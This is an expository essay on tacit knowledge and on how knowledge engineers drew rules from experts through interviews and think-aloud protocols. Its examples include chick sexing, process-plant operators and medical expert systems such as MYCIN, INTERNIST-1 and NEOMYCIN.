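| Competent | Chooses a goal and plans how to reach it | Picks the fastest route and ignores the scenery |
| Proficient | Sees at once what matters, then works out what to do | Feels that he is taking a wet bend too fast, then decides whether to brake |
| Expert | Sees at once what to do | Eases off the accelerator without deciding to |

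On their account, an expert responds to a situation because it resembles earlier ones, and no longer uses rules, even unconsciously. When a knowledge engineer asks for rules, the expert has to think like a beginner again and gives the ones remembered from training, so a program built on them may become competent but won't become expert.

The Dreyfus brothers described Air Force instructors who taught trainee pilots to scan their instruments in a fixed order. When psychologists tracked the instructors' eyes, they found that the instructors didn't follow it themselves. This is good evidence that experts may teach rules they don't use, but weaker evidence that they use no rules, since an instructor could be following a more complicated rule that depends on what the last dial showed.

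In their own experiment, the brothers had the chess master Julio Kaplan add up numbers that he heard about once a second while he played chess at five seconds a move. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan can't have been reasoning through his moves in words, so the result supports the brothers' description of what expertise feels like, though it comes from only one player. It also fits Anderson's account, because a skill that practice had compiled into rules would leave a player free to add numbers too.

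### Lasers that nobody could build from the papers

The sociologist Harry Collins reported in 1974 on British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. He found that none had built a working one from published articles alone. Those that succeeded had been in personal contact with someone whose laser worked, and even that was not always enough.

This seems to show that the articles left out knowledge the builders needed, but there could be several reasons for that. The laboratories were competing, and some kept things back. Others left out details they didn't know were important, such as the need to keep certain electrical leads short. A builder who copied the layout of a working laser would get this right without noticing, while one who worked from a circuit diagram could easily get it wrong. Once someone had recognised the problem, "keep the leads short" was a good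 written rule.

Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) distinguishes knowledge that people happen not to have made explicit, because of secrecy or oversight, from bodily skill and from understanding that people get only by belonging to a society. The leads are an example of oversight. To find such a detail, a knowledge engineer needs to compare cases that worked with cases that failed, because the expert can't report something he has never noticed.

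### A minute's instruction in sexing chicks

Egg producers want to separate male from female chicks on the day they hatch, to avoid wasting feed on the males. Professional sexers look at a pinhead-sized bump inside the chick's vent and decide in about half a second, and they often can't say how. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, quotes one who saw nothing there "but I knew it was a cockerel". He mentions a similar difficulty in 1940, when Britain urgently needed people who could identify aircraft. Skilled spotters didn't know how they had learned to do it or how to teach it.

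Horsey argues that such experts respond to particular features even when they seem to take in the whole at a glance. He compares them with readers, who feel that they recognise whole words. Yet when experimenters asked people whether a word named a flower, they often said yes to "rows", which sounds like "rose". They had evidently turned the letters into sounds without noticing. That is a good reason to distrust the feeling of seeing something whole, but it can't show which features a chick sexer uses or whether anyone could write them down.

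Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to write down the cues that experts use. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and had him circle the important area in each of 18 pictures. They saw that a bump in the circled areas was rounded in males and flat or pointed in females, and Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. He could point to the evidence, other sexers had some words for it ("round" and "pointy"), and the researchers supplied the general rule.

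They put it on one sheet of paper, which took about a minute to read, and tested it on students and staff who had never sexed a chick. Everyone sorted the 18 pictures twice.

| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the instructions in between | 60.5% | 84% |
| 16 novices without instructions | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Five professional sexers (one attempt) | 72% | |

The instructed novices also began making the professionals' mistakes. Across the pictures, the correlation between the two groups' scores rose from .21 to .82. This suggests the rule captures something about how professionals judge these pictures, as well as giving the right answers.

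The experiment doesn't show that a minute's reading can replace years of practice. The researchers tested the rule on the same 18 pictures they had used to find it, which gave it an unfair advantage. Most of the pictures showed rare and difficult types. Several of the professionals also disliked judging from pictures, because they normally press on the bump to see how it changes. If the scores were weighted by how common each type is, the instructed novices would get 89.8% right and the professionals 84.1%. The professionals said they got over 99% right at work.

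The last few percentage points of accuracy matter a great deal in chick sexing. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid sexers a cent for each chick they got right and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. On a thousand chicks, a sexer who was right 99.4% of the time would earn $7.84, while one who was right 89.8% of the time would owe the hatchery $26.72.

Professional chick sexers said they needed about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, then years to learn all the rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar think that sexers follow the simple rule for most chicks and match the odd ones to types they remember. Most sexers had never seen the rule written down. An album might help teach many of the rare types too, though the researchers didn't try one.

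This is a strong counterexample to the idea that if experts don't explain what they know, it can't be written down. A follower of Polanyi could still point out that the instructions tell people to look for something round "like a ball or watermelon", which relies on readers already knowing how to recognize roundness. A computer program in 1987 would have needed far more than one sheet of instructions to do the same task.

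### Programs with rules and programs without

Some rule-based programs performed well by the standards of human experts. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, recommended drugs for serious infections. Victor Yu and colleagues (1979) had eight specialists judge treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who or what had proposed them. The judges rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, while the ratings for five specialists on Stanford's medical faculty ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%. Ten patients are too few to show that MYCIN was better, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that written rules can't produce more than competent performance. The test didn't require MYCIN to examine patients, because doctors had already summarized each case in writing.

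A written program can also beat experts without working as they do. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second. Its win is evidence against the view that only human intuition can produce expert play. But it doesn't support the idea that chess masters could have explained their own play as rules, because the program used a method no human could use.

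Programs that learn from examples bear more directly on the Dreyfus brothers' argument. An artificial neural network starts with no rules for its task. It adjusts a very large number of weights until its outputs fit the examples, or until it wins more often. In 2017, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games or advice, and beat one of the strongest conventional programs. The brothers were right, at least in fields like chess, that a machine could get further by learning from experience than by using the rules experts describe.

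Such a network is still an exact procedure, since a patient person could do its multiplications and additions on paper and arrive at the same move. So rules can produce expert chess if "rules" means any procedure that someone could write down and follow mechanically. But the network doesn't show whether a manageable set of statements in words that an expert would recognise could do the same. Similarly, if a network learned to sex chicks perfectly from a million photographs, that would not show whether a short rule about round and pointed bumps works for most chicks.

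Nor does AlphaZero's success show whether human masters rely on remembered cases, compiled rules or both.

The brothers were more hopeful about neural networks than about expert systems, but in 1988 they doubted that a network would generalise from its examples as people do unless it had something like a human body and human needs. Language models are a better test of this doubt than chess, where the rules settle who has won. They learn mostly from text and cope with a great deal of ordinary conversation without bodies, which suggests that the brothers set the requirement too high.

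## What did knowledge engineers get from interviews and think-aloud sessions?

Interviews mostly gave knowledge engineers a field's vocabulary, its standard cases, and general rules that sounded right. They learned from think-aloud sessions what an expert noticed and decided in a particular case, but seldom how the observations led to the decision. They had to work out many of those links themselves, then run the program to find out which were wrong.

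### Interview, write, run, revise

In 1983 Bruce Buchanan and colleagues published a standard account of how to build an expert system. The engineer and the expert first agree on what problem the program should solve. The engineer then works out the main concepts and how they relate, chooses a way to represent them, writes rules and tests them. If the tests go badly, she returns to an earlier stage. In practice, she might write a few dozen rules after the first interviews, run them on old cases, and show the expert the program's mistakes.

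The expert's task becomes easier once there is a program to criticise. In the first interview he has to state his rules, and both sides of the psychological dispute expected such answers to contain a good deal of theory. Later he only has to react to a wrong answer in a particular case. An operator who recited the 80 percent rule might see that the program has left the valve open at 70 and say at once, "Not with the pump like that." He may still be guessing, but the case has reminded him of something the general question did not.

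Randall Davis built a program called TEIRESIAS in the 1970s to help doctors correct MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for infections. When MYCIN reached a wrong conclusion, the doctor could trace it back through the rules and change the one at fault. TEIRESIAS also compared each new rule with existing rules on the same subject. If most of them included a condition that the new rule lacked, TEIRESIAS prompted the doctor to check whether he had forgotten that condition.

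This let an expert check the program's reasoning steps as well as its answer. But he could only say whether the steps were reasonable, and a doctor may approve of reasoning that he never uses himself.

Untested cases were probably a bigger practical problem. Suppose the pump fails in one fill out of 200, and the engineer tests her rules on 60 past fills chosen at random. The chance that none of the 60 has a pump failure is 0.995⁶⁰, or about 74%, so her rules could easily get them all right and still be useless when the pump fails. She can search the records for unusual fills, but only for the kinds that she or the operator thinks of.

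This problem is smaller in a narrow field, which has fewer kinds of case to miss. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) compared the inflated expectations of the time with actual projects and observed that programs often succeeded because their focus was narrow.

### What the builders complained about

Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck wrote in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that computer scientists had to mine "jewels of knowledge" out of experts' heads one by one in interviews. They called this the critical bottleneck in artificial intelligence. They also described experts who agree with a textbook rule and then add that anyone who has seen enough patients or rocks knows the rule isn't true.

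The mining metaphor suggests that the rules are already in the expert's head in finished form. Nisbett and Wilson would have denied this, and Ericsson and Simon never claimed it. Buchanan and colleagues attributed more of the difficulty to communication, since the engineer knows much less about the field than the expert does. Donald Waterman, in *A Guide to Expert Systems* (1986), thought experts become less able to describe their knowledge as they become more competent, much as Anderson's theory of practice predicts.

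The psychologist Paul Johnson gave the best-known example of the problem in 1983. He had studied a colleague at a medical school who taught students one way of making a diagnosis and used another with patients. When Johnson pointed this out, the colleague said he was aware of it. He explained that he had no idea how he made diagnoses but needed something to teach, so he made up plausible methods and hoped students could turn them into effective ones.

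Unlike Nisbett and Wilson's subjects, this doctor knew that his account was invented. He admitted it because Johnson had watched him work and could ask why his account didn't match what he did. An engineer who only interviewed him would probably have written down the classroom method.

That is one anecdote about one doctor, but van Someren and colleagues warn that architects, too, may describe the formal design methods they learned in training even when they don't follow them. They also discuss a study by Ronald Hamel in which architects thought aloud for up to two hours while designing a children's centre. Hamel found that they repeatedly analysed a problem, proposed a solution, worked it out and evaluated it, although many architects believe that their ideas flow without any structure until a design emerges. One architect, for example, considered a water tap for the playground, replaced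 it with a tub that children could put their feet in, and then worried about the mess in winter.

Hamel had expected these cycles and designed his categories to find them, so the protocols are weaker evidence against the architects' own view than they seem. But an engineer could use the remarks about the tub without accepting Hamel's theory. They give her reasons for and against a design, which she wouldn't have found in the finished drawing.

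In 1987, Robert Hoffman reviewed methods for eliciting experts' knowledge, drawing on his work with people who interpret aerial photographs. He judged each method partly by how much new information it produced for the time it took, and found unstructured interviews inefficient. He preferred to study the field's documents first, so that he didn't spend an expert's time on basic questions such as what limestone is. He could then ask the expert to correct a draft of what he had learned, or to interpret photographs that were difficult or lacked the usual background information.

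A later review, *Eliciting knowledge from experts* (Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1995), grouped the methods into interviews, studies of experts' usual tasks, and contrived tasks that can reveal reasoning without asking experts about it. Researchers still widely use interviews when first exploring a field, according to *Examining expertise using interviews and verbal protocols* (Van de Wiel, 2017).

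Some practitioners thought the complaints were exaggerated. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, D'Agapeyeff drew on one company's experience to argue that elicitation may be fairly simple, rather difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise. This seems sensible, since it is much easier to elicit knowledge from a clerk who applies written lending rules than from a man who judges pumps by their sound.

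### Five furnaces

Psychologists had been recording industrial operators' thoughts for years before most expert systems existed. Bainbridge (1974), in *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task*, studied people controlling the electricity supply to five steel-making furnaces in a computer simulation. The real steelworks paid heavy penalties if it used more than a fixed amount of electricity in any half-hour.

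Suppose the limit is an average of 50 megawatts and the furnaces are drawing 60. If the controller expects a furnace to finish a stage halfway through the period and bring the total down to 40, he should do nothing, because the average will be 50. If he expects no such change, he has to cut the power to a furnace. The right response to the same reading depends on what he expects. Controllers also acted only nine or ten times an hour. Bainbridge therefore couldn't learn much by comparing their actions with the readings, so she asked them to think aloud.

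She divided the transcripts into phrases and sorted them into eleven types, such as current power use, a furnace's present state, its predicted state, and the choice of an action. She then grouped neighbouring phrases about the same thing and drew flow diagrams of the routines that could have produced them, using capital letters for what the controller had said and lower-case letters for what he must have done to say it. About a dozen routines accounted for most of the phrases.

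The controllers said very little about their strategy, so Bainbridge had to infer why they moved from one routine to another. She collected all the transitions and looked by trial and error for the smallest set of conditions that would account for them. When power use was acceptable, a controller reviewed the furnaces and predicted their next changes. When it was not, he first checked whether an expected change would correct it, and if not, he chose a furnace whose power he could cut. This description could easily be turned into a program, but the conditions that determine the order of its steps would be Bainbridge's inferences, and a different set might also have fitted the transitions.

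The protocols did reveal things that the controllers' actions did not. Bainbridge found little difference between experienced operators and university students in measures of how they controlled the furnaces. But beginners' protocols showed them reacting to errors in power use and reviewing the furnaces in alphabetical order, while experienced operators predicted changes and grouped furnaces that were at the same stage. The protocols could also explain some apparently foolish actions. For example, a controller might plan to cut the power when a furnace changed stage, then make the cut without noticing that another change had made it unnecessary.

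Bainbridge acknowledged that protocols are incomplete and not necessarily reliable, and that her analysis had to assume that speech did not distort the thinking behind it. Some of her conclusions depend heavily on this assumption. For example, controllers sometimes didn't mention an important change in power use until they had finished reviewing the furnaces. She inferred from how they spoke that they had only just noticed it, but they may have seen it earlier and kept quiet until they had time to deal with it.

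### What power-station operators left out

Rasmussen (1976), in *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator*, described verbal protocols from operators starting up real power stations. The protocols were mainly a series of what he called "states of knowledge": what condition the plant was in, what the operators were doing, and what had to happen next. They gave very little information about how an operator got from one state to another. Operators seldom mentioned an instrument's exact reading unless they had to compare it with a prescribed value.

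Rasmussen thought it more likely that the operators were using processes they could not put into words than that they had found it hard to keep talking for so long. One reason to agree with him is that they gave more detail when part of the job was unfamiliar. If the effort of talking had been the problem, they should have said less at those points, because they had more to think about.

Rasmussen charted the steps that a novice would need, from noticing that something required attention, through identifying the state of the plant and choosing a goal, to planning and carrying out an action. A skilled operator skips some of these steps. He may see a pattern of readings and know at once which task to do. Rasmussen also found that operators kept track of the plant by convenient secondary signs, such as the clicking of relays. An engineer who wrote her rules from the instrument panel would miss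 these signs.

Since unfamiliar work produced more detail, Rasmussen turned to electronics technicians who were looking for faults, and he and a colleague analysed 40 of their protocols. The protocols were detailed enough for the two to describe the searches as standard routines linked by rules of thumb. In normal workshop conditions, the technicians usually followed the signal through the equipment and made a quick judgment at each point. They kept to this method even when they could have found the fault sooner by thinking carefully about the readings. When readings were unpleasant or risky to take, they reasoned more carefully about how the equipment worked.

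Rasmussen concluded that an investigator can derive a step-by-step procedure directly from skilled workers' protocols only in special conditions. Protocols from process operators are usually only a guide to what the operators are doing. An engineer can get an operator to say more by giving him an unusual fault, but he may then reason in a way that he never does on an ordinary shift, which is a problem unless the engineer wants a program for unusual faults.

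### From a transcript to a rule

Suppose the engineer records the valve operator thinking aloud during a fill. The operator says, "Sixty-six, okay. Pump's a bit rough. Seventy already. No, shut it," and then shuts the feed. The plant's log shows that the level rose from 66 to 70 percent in one minute.

She first divides his words into segments and gives each one a code.

| The operator's words | The engineer's code | What the engineer infers |
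|---|---|---|
| "Sixty-six," | Reads the level | Nothing more, since the log confirms it |
| "okay." | Judges the level | He is comparing it with a limit that he hasn't stated |
| "Pump's a bit rough." | Notices a sound | He knows how the pump should sound |
| "Seventy already." | Reads the level and judges the change | The level has risen faster than he expected |
| "No, shut it." | Decides | The pump, the rise or both led to the decision |

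Only the first column comes from the operator. The engineer has to infer the missing condition, and at least four fit what he said: the level climbing fast, the pump sounding rough, both together, or either one. If she chose now, she might well choose the fast climb, because a program can monitor a level gauge more easily than the sound of a pump.

Instead, she writes down all four and finds two simulated fills for which they make different predictions. The level is 70 percent in both.

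| Condition for shutting the feed | Fast climb, smooth pump | Slow climb, rough pump |
|---|---|---|
| Fast climb | Shut | Leave open |
| Rough pump | Leave open | Shut |
| Both together | Leave open | Leave open |
| Either one | Shut | Shut |

If the expert leaves the valve open in the first fill and shuts it in the second, the rough pump is the only explanation that fits both decisions. The engineer then has better grounds for writing "if the pump is rough, shut the feed", because the expert mentioned the pump without prompting and his decision changed when the pump did. She should repeat both fills in case one of his responses was a slip, and vary the level because he might not shut the feed for a rough pump when the tank is nearly empty. She still has to find out what he means by "rough".

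Another way to test such rules is to teach them to people. Duncan and Praetorius (1987) drew rules for diagnosing faults from what process operators said, and used them in training, partly to test how much of the operators' knowledge the rules captured. They expected some distortion because experts have to make an effort to put their knowledge into words and in sequence. A trainee can at least hear the pump, but he may also fill a gap in the rules with common sense, which could make the rules look more complete than they are.

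### Which psychologists did the manuals follow?

Writers on knowledge elicitation often cited both sides of the dispute. They used Nisbett and Wilson's work to warn against asking experts for their rules, and Ericsson and Simon's to justify recording experts at work. These uses were quite consistent, because both sides distrusted general questions. Van Someren and colleagues similarly say psychologists have shown that people's general accounts of their work are not very reliable, and they recommend thinking aloud instead. Their manual follows Ericsson and Simon's procedure fairly closely, covering warm-up tasks, prompting and agreement between coders.

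In one method from Waterman's guide, the expert solves realistic problems aloud while the engineer asks for the reasons behind each step. Ericsson and Simon would class this as Level 3 verbalization, and similar questioning seems to have changed how the clinical psychologists in Baranowski's study weighed the evidence.

Breaking the rule by asking for reasons may sometimes be useful. People who had to give reasons for their moves solved the Tower of Hanoi better, and an expert who has to justify each step might likewise produce better rules than the ones he normally follows. Most knowledge engineers cared more about a working program than about an accurate model of the expert. But an engineer who uses Waterman's method can't claim that her program reasons as the expert does, even if every rule in the program comes from the recording.

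Praetorius and Duncan defended questioning, though they agreed that people's answers about their actions are fallible. They pointed out that in everyday life we deal with this by asking again in different ways until we have narrowed down the possible answers. This works well when the engineer has misunderstood a word or the operator has misunderstood a question. It works less well when the operator doesn't know the answer, because he may settle on a plausible reason and repeat it however the engineer asks.

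It is hard to say how often working engineers followed any of this advice. In *The problem of knowledge elicitation*, the editor of *The Knowledge Engineering Review* recalled that he had tried to find out how research ideas were developing in engineering practice and found that nobody knew.

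## What did physicians' think-aloud protocols contribute to medical expert systems?

Physicians' protocols gave builders of medical programs a general picture of diagnosis, in which a doctor thinks of a few possible diseases early and then tests them. They also led some builders to change how their programs stored knowledge. The protocols supplied much less of the programs' medical knowledge, which came mostly from the literature and from long collaboration with individual specialists.

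Medical researchers published both protocols and programs, often within a few years of each other, so we can check who influenced whom. Some of the best-known programs are older than the protocol studies they resemble.

### A few guesses, made early

Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka published the best-known study, *Medical Problem Solving*, in 1978. They videotaped physicians examining actors who played patients, then had the physicians watch the tapes and comment on their own thinking. The physicians thought of a few diagnoses early and used them to decide what to find out next. For example, a doctor who sees a swollen leg might think of a blood clot and an infection, then ask about recent long flights, which can lead to clots, and check for a fever, which can be a sign of infection.

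In the studies of the time, as summarised by Feltovich, Johnson and colleagues in *LCS*, experienced and inexperienced doctors considered about the same number of hypotheses and formed the first one after about the same amount of information. But Elstein's experts were better at judging what a finding implied for a given disease. Skill also depended on the case, so the same physician could do well with one patient and badly with another. A program that copied only the general method would therefore have copied only what experts share with beginners.

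In *Causal Reasoning in Medicine*, Kuipers and Kassirer (1984) objected that Elstein's group had relied on comments physicians made afterwards, which may be guesses rather than memories. Kassirer and Anthony Gorry had avoided this problem in a 1978 study by using verbatim transcripts of physicians responding to a prepared case. Like Elstein's group, they found that physicians formed hypotheses early, so the finding doesn't depend on the videotapes.

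All these cases were staged to some extent. Kuipers and Kassirer preferred a printed case summary to an actor playing the patient because it was cheaper and, they thought, revealed more about how physicians represent what they know. They pointed out that doctors often discuss patients from written summaries. But a physician who is given all the findings doesn't have to choose what to ask, so builders can't learn from the protocol how a program should question a patient.

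### The missing click

Feltovich and colleagues, who first presented their study in 1980, wanted to know what advantage experts had, if not a better method. Twelve people at the University of Minnesota diagnosed four children's heart disease from typed files. Four of the twelve were medical students who had just finished a six-week course, and four were trainees who had each looked after about 150 such patients. The other four were experts, two of whom had practised for over 20 years and seen between 5,000 and 10,000 patients. Everyone read the findings aloud in a fixed order and reported any thoughts about the diagnosis.

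In one case, the child had a narrowing just below the aortic valve, which is rarer than a narrowing of the valve itself. A vibration in the chest suggested the more common disease, but the next finding, the absence of a clicking sound from the heart, was strong evidence against it. One of the two senior experts had already mentioned narrowing at, above and below the valve. The other had said, "Until proved otherwise, now, he must have valvular aortic stenosis," but turned to the alternatives as soon as he read about the missing click. Both got the case right, as did two of the trainees. The other eight people chose narrowing of the valve itself.

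Six of those eight never mentioned the correct disease while working on the case, but they all knew something about it when the researchers interviewed them afterwards. An engineer who only asked them about heart diseases would have missed that they didn't think of this one when they needed to.

The protocols also exposed a mistaken belief about causes. One student and one trainee were puzzled by the missing click, but stopped worrying when the X-ray showed an enlarged aorta. They seem to have thought the enlarged aorta produces the click, when the narrowed valve causes both. Their introductory textbook, written by James Moller, one of the researchers, stated or strongly implied the same error. A program built from the textbook could have made the same mistake.

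In another case, the textbook rule was that a leftward electrical axis on the heart tracing suggested a disease called tricuspid atresia. The baby's axis was +50 degrees, which technically counted as leftward at four days old, and three of the four trainees chose tricuspid atresia. Three of the four experts correctly chose pulmonary atresia, explaining that +50 was not far enough to the left. To diagnose tricuspid atresia, they would have wanted an axis around zero or below.

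This is the kind of unwritten exception a knowledge engineer hopes to find. But the experts gave the figure partly in discussions after the experiment, so she would still have to test it on other cases.

Feltovich and colleagues' inferences about memory are harder to accept. When an expert mentioned several related diseases together, they took this as evidence that he stored them as a group. When the other senior expert named only one, they suggested that he had silently considered the rest. His quick switch to the alternatives partly supports this, but it is hard to see what he could have said that would have counted against it.

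The program DIAGNOSER helped to test some of these ideas. David Swanson had written it by 1978, after long consultation with one children's heart specialist. Johnson and colleagues (1981) compared its reasoning with that of students, trainees and experts. They then used it to predict which findings would mislead people with particular gaps in their knowledge, and tested those predictions on new participants. Such a test is better evidence than showing that a program fits protocols its builders have already read, because the new participants could have made different mistakes from those predicted.

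### Explaining forwards

Vimla Patel and Guy Groen (1986) gave seven cardiologists a short description of a patient with an infection of the heart's inner lining. The cardiologists wrote down what they remembered of it, explained the physiology behind the illness, and gave a diagnosis. The four who got it right reasoned forwards in their explanations, from the findings to the disease. The three who got it wrong also reasoned backwards, from a suspected disease to the findings it would explain.

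These explanations are weak evidence of how the cardiologists reached their diagnoses. The cardiologists weren't thinking aloud, and someone who has already recognised a disease can present the argument for it in any order. Being right may also make a forward explanation easier, because a cardiologist with the wrong disease in mind has to suppose something else to account for the findings that don't fit. Monteiro and Norman (2013) report in *Diagnostic Reasoning* that other researchers have since shown that the link between expertise and forward reasoning may be an artefact of the experiment.

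### One resident and one kidney disease

Kuipers and Kassirer wanted to find out what form a program's medical knowledge should take. Methods like TEIRESIAS, which helped doctors correct MYCIN's rules, let an expert add knowledge only in a form the designers had already chosen. So Kuipers and Kassirer recorded physicians explaining a disease, to see what kinds of facts a program would need to represent.

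They chose nephrotic syndrome, in which a diseased kidney lets protein leak from the blood into the urine. Protein in the blood draws water back from the surrounding tissues, so when it runs low, water collects in the tissues. The kidney responds to the loss of fluid from the blood by retaining salt, and with it water, much of which also ends up in the tissues. This usually makes the face and legs swell. The patient in this case was on a low-salt diet and had no swelling, and the physicians had to explain its absence.

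Kuipers and Kassirer recruited senior physicians, second-year residents and medical students, but their article describes only one resident. They expected residents to be the most informative because a senior physician might see the answer at once and a student might never find it. While the resident thought aloud and diagnosed a case, the interviewer only reminded him to keep talking. The interviewer then questioned him about particular topics.

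The main analysis covers 20 short lines in which the resident explains how low protein causes swelling. Kuipers and Kassirer first listed what he referred to: two substances, two places, one concentration, four pressures and two flows. They then identified five causal claims. Four describe how one quantity depends on another, for example that proteins in the blood draw fluid in from the tissues. The fifth describes a change, in which very low protein weakens this pull and lets fluid escape more easily.

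The resident gave no numbers. He spoke of low protein and decreased pressure, so Kuipers and Kassirer built a model that uses only comparisons and directions of change. Let *P* be the amount of fluid in the blood, *T* the amount in the tissues, *h* the pressure pushing fluid out of the blood, and *F* the net flow from blood to tissues. Part of the model is then

*h* = M⁺(*P*)  d*T*/d*t* = *F*  d*P*/d*t* = −*F*

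M⁺ stands for any function that always increases, so the program can use it without a figure for how much the pressure rises when the blood contains more fluid. It needs only the fact that the pressure rises. In the other two equations, any fluid the blood loses goes into the tissues.

The program starts with too little protein in the blood and a normal amount of fluid everywhere. It then works out three successive states.

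| Quantity | First state | Second state | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein in the blood | Low | Low | Low |
| Fluid in the blood | Normal, falling | Low, falling | Low, steady |
| Fluid in the tissues | Normal, rising | High, rising | High, steady |
| Net flow into the tissues | Outward, shrinking | Outward, shrinking | None |

The flow of fluid out of the blood shrinks because the blood's pressure falls as it loses fluid, while its remaining protein becomes more concentrated and pulls fluid back more strongly. Eventually the flows in and out balance, with too much fluid in the tissues and too little in the blood. The shortage in the blood makes the kidney retain salt, so the program could pass this result to a model of the kidney.

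Kuipers and Kassirer acknowledge that the resident's explanation covers only the first state. They took the physiology from a textbook, and none of his phrases correspond to the equations for d*T*/d*t* and d*P*/d*t*, which they added because the program couldn't predict anything without them. They also had to distinguish low quantities from falling ones, which they found hard to do from the transcript. They suggest that he may have run the whole simulation in his head and left out the later steps because they are complicated to describe. But he may simply have learned that low protein causes swelling and never simulated anything.

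### What one protocol can support

Kuipers and Kassirer called their approach a "methodology of discovery", meant to suggest hypotheses about how physicians represent knowledge. One clear explanation can be enough to show that a program's way of representing knowledge is too limited. If a competent physician explains a disease by how pressures and flows depend on each other, a program that stores only links such as "low protein causes swelling" can't represent everything the physician said.

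One protocol can't show how common this way of explaining is. Even if only one physician in five used it, there would be a one-in-five chance of finding it in the first physician recorded. The protocol also can't show the limits of what the physician knew, so the interviewer questioned him afterwards. When asked such questions, physicians at every level could give only very weak accounts of what causes the pressures, though the more expert ones used the concepts correctly.

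The protocol is also better evidence of what the resident knew about the kidney than of how he made the diagnosis. Kuipers and Kassirer deliberately selected passages where he presented medical knowledge and left out his opinions about his own thinking. That was a sensible response to Nisbett and Wilson, whom they cite, but an explanation of a disease doesn't show how someone diagnoses it.

Choosing a resident may have widened this gap. Schmidt (2007) reports in *How expertise develops in medicine* that intermediate students tend to use detailed knowledge when they think aloud about a case, and remember more of its details than experts do. If residents are similar, their protocols may be a good source for a program that has to explain diseases, but a poor guide to how experts diagnose.

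Kuipers and Kassirer thought that once builders had used protocols to find the right form for the knowledge, they might get much of the content from scientific papers by turning exact equations into looser statements about the direction of change. They republished the work in 1987 as *Knowledge Acquisition by Analysis of Verbatim Protocols*, in a book for builders of expert systems.

### Which programs learned from doctors?

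The Present Illness Program questioned patients with swelling of the kind found in nephrotic syndrome. Pauker, Gorry, Kassirer and Schwartz described it in 1976, two years before the studies by Elstein's group and by Kassirer and Gorry came out, so those publications can't have shaped the original program. But its builders said they had started by observing clinicians, then revised the program until its questioning closely resembled that of the clinicians in their own group.

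The program's builders kept changing it until it agreed with the observations, so it is a poor test of whether those observations were right. It questioned patients like a doctor, but it did badly when a patient had two diseases at once, because it treated all diseases as competing explanations.

Some of the same researchers continued this work. Patil, Szolovits and Schwartz (1981) were building a program to diagnose disturbances of the body's salts and acidity. In *Causal Understanding of Patient Illness in Medical Diagnosis*, they say that studying clinicians convinced them that a program must consider a case at several levels of detail.

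The evidence that think-aloud protocols influenced INTERNIST-1 is weaker. The computer scientist Harry Pople and the physician Jack Myers began developing the program in Pittsburgh in the early 1970s. It stored numbers for how strongly each finding suggested a disease, how often the finding occurred in that disease, and how important it was to explain. It used these to score possible diseases, then asked questions to decide between the leading ones. This resembles the early guesses and guided questions of Elstein's physicians, but Pople had described the program before Elstein's study appeared, and its knowledge came from Myers and the medical literature. Pople's *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems* (1982) did refer to studies of human thinking, but as evidence that people are biased towards keeping their initial view of a problem, which he had little reason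 to copy.

Someone who wanted an expert system only to give good answers could reasonably have ignored the protocols. In 1982 Miller, Pople and Myers tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 difficult cases from a medical journal, which involved 43 diagnoses. The program got 25 right, the hospital's doctors 28, and the experts who discussed the cases 35. It came close to the hospital's doctors by adding up scores in a way that no protocol had shown doctors using. MYCIN had likewise matched specialists at choosing treatments, although it searched exhaustively through its rules.

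William Clancey wanted instead to use MYCIN's knowledge to teach medical students. He found that its rules mixed medical facts with instructions for using them. One rule, for example, had the program check that a patient was over 17 before asking whether he was an alcoholic. The age check was there to keep the program from asking about a child's drinking and had nothing to do with the infection, but a student couldn't tell this from the rule.

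In 1980, Clancey's group began giving cases to a physician and analysing his protocols. In *Acquiring, Representing, and Evaluating A Competence Model of Diagnostic Strategy*, Clancey (1985) explains that they didn't want to give him another formal language because he might distort what he knew to fit it, just to oblige them. The group had meant only to sort diseases and findings into categories, but his approach was so clear, and so unlike MYCIN's, that they decided to model it.

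The resulting program, NEOMYCIN, kept its diagnostic strategy separate from its medical facts. The strategy consisted of "metarules", or rules about how to use other rules, which didn't mention particular diseases. For example, when the first findings suggested a disease, the program checked the broader class of diseases it belonged to before looking at more specific forms. A student could learn this strategy and apply it to diseases the program didn't cover.

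Clancey names the Present Illness Program, the 1978 studies by Elstein's group and by Kassirer, and Feltovich's experiment among the work that influenced NEOMYCIN. He says several of these studies suggested that diagnostic strategy was a separate body of knowledge worth writing down. The influence of published protocol studies is better documented for NEOMYCIN than for the other programs discussed here.

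That doesn't make it an accurate model of the physician. He was also a teacher, and Clancey used his explanations as well as his behaviour on cases. The medical teacher whom Paul Johnson studied had invented the methods he taught, and this physician could have done something similar. His behaviour on cases may not show how he reasoned either. As Clancey recognised, a physician who asks about recent travel may be testing a particular hypothesis or asking a question he asks everyone. This matters less for a teaching program, because a clear strategy may help students even if their teacher doesn't follow it.

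The programs also influenced psychological research. *NEOMYCIN* (Clancey and Letsinger, 1981) described expert reasoning as "forward-directed" five years before Patel and Groen published their experiment. According to Monteiro and Norman, Patel and Groen derived their theory from research on artificial intelligence. The agreement between the program and the experiment is therefore not independent evidence that experts reason forwards.

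### What survived

Later reviewers mostly accepted the early account of how doctors form and test hypotheses, but stopped using it to explain expertise. In a review covering more than 30 years of research, Norman found little evidence that general features of the reasoning process could characterise diagnosis. He linked expertise to the combined use of several kinds of knowledge in memory. Monteiro and Norman wrote that experts thought of better hypotheses, not more hypotheses earlier. *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, which Elstein co-wrote in 2002, also says that experienced physicians' hypotheses are better than novices'.

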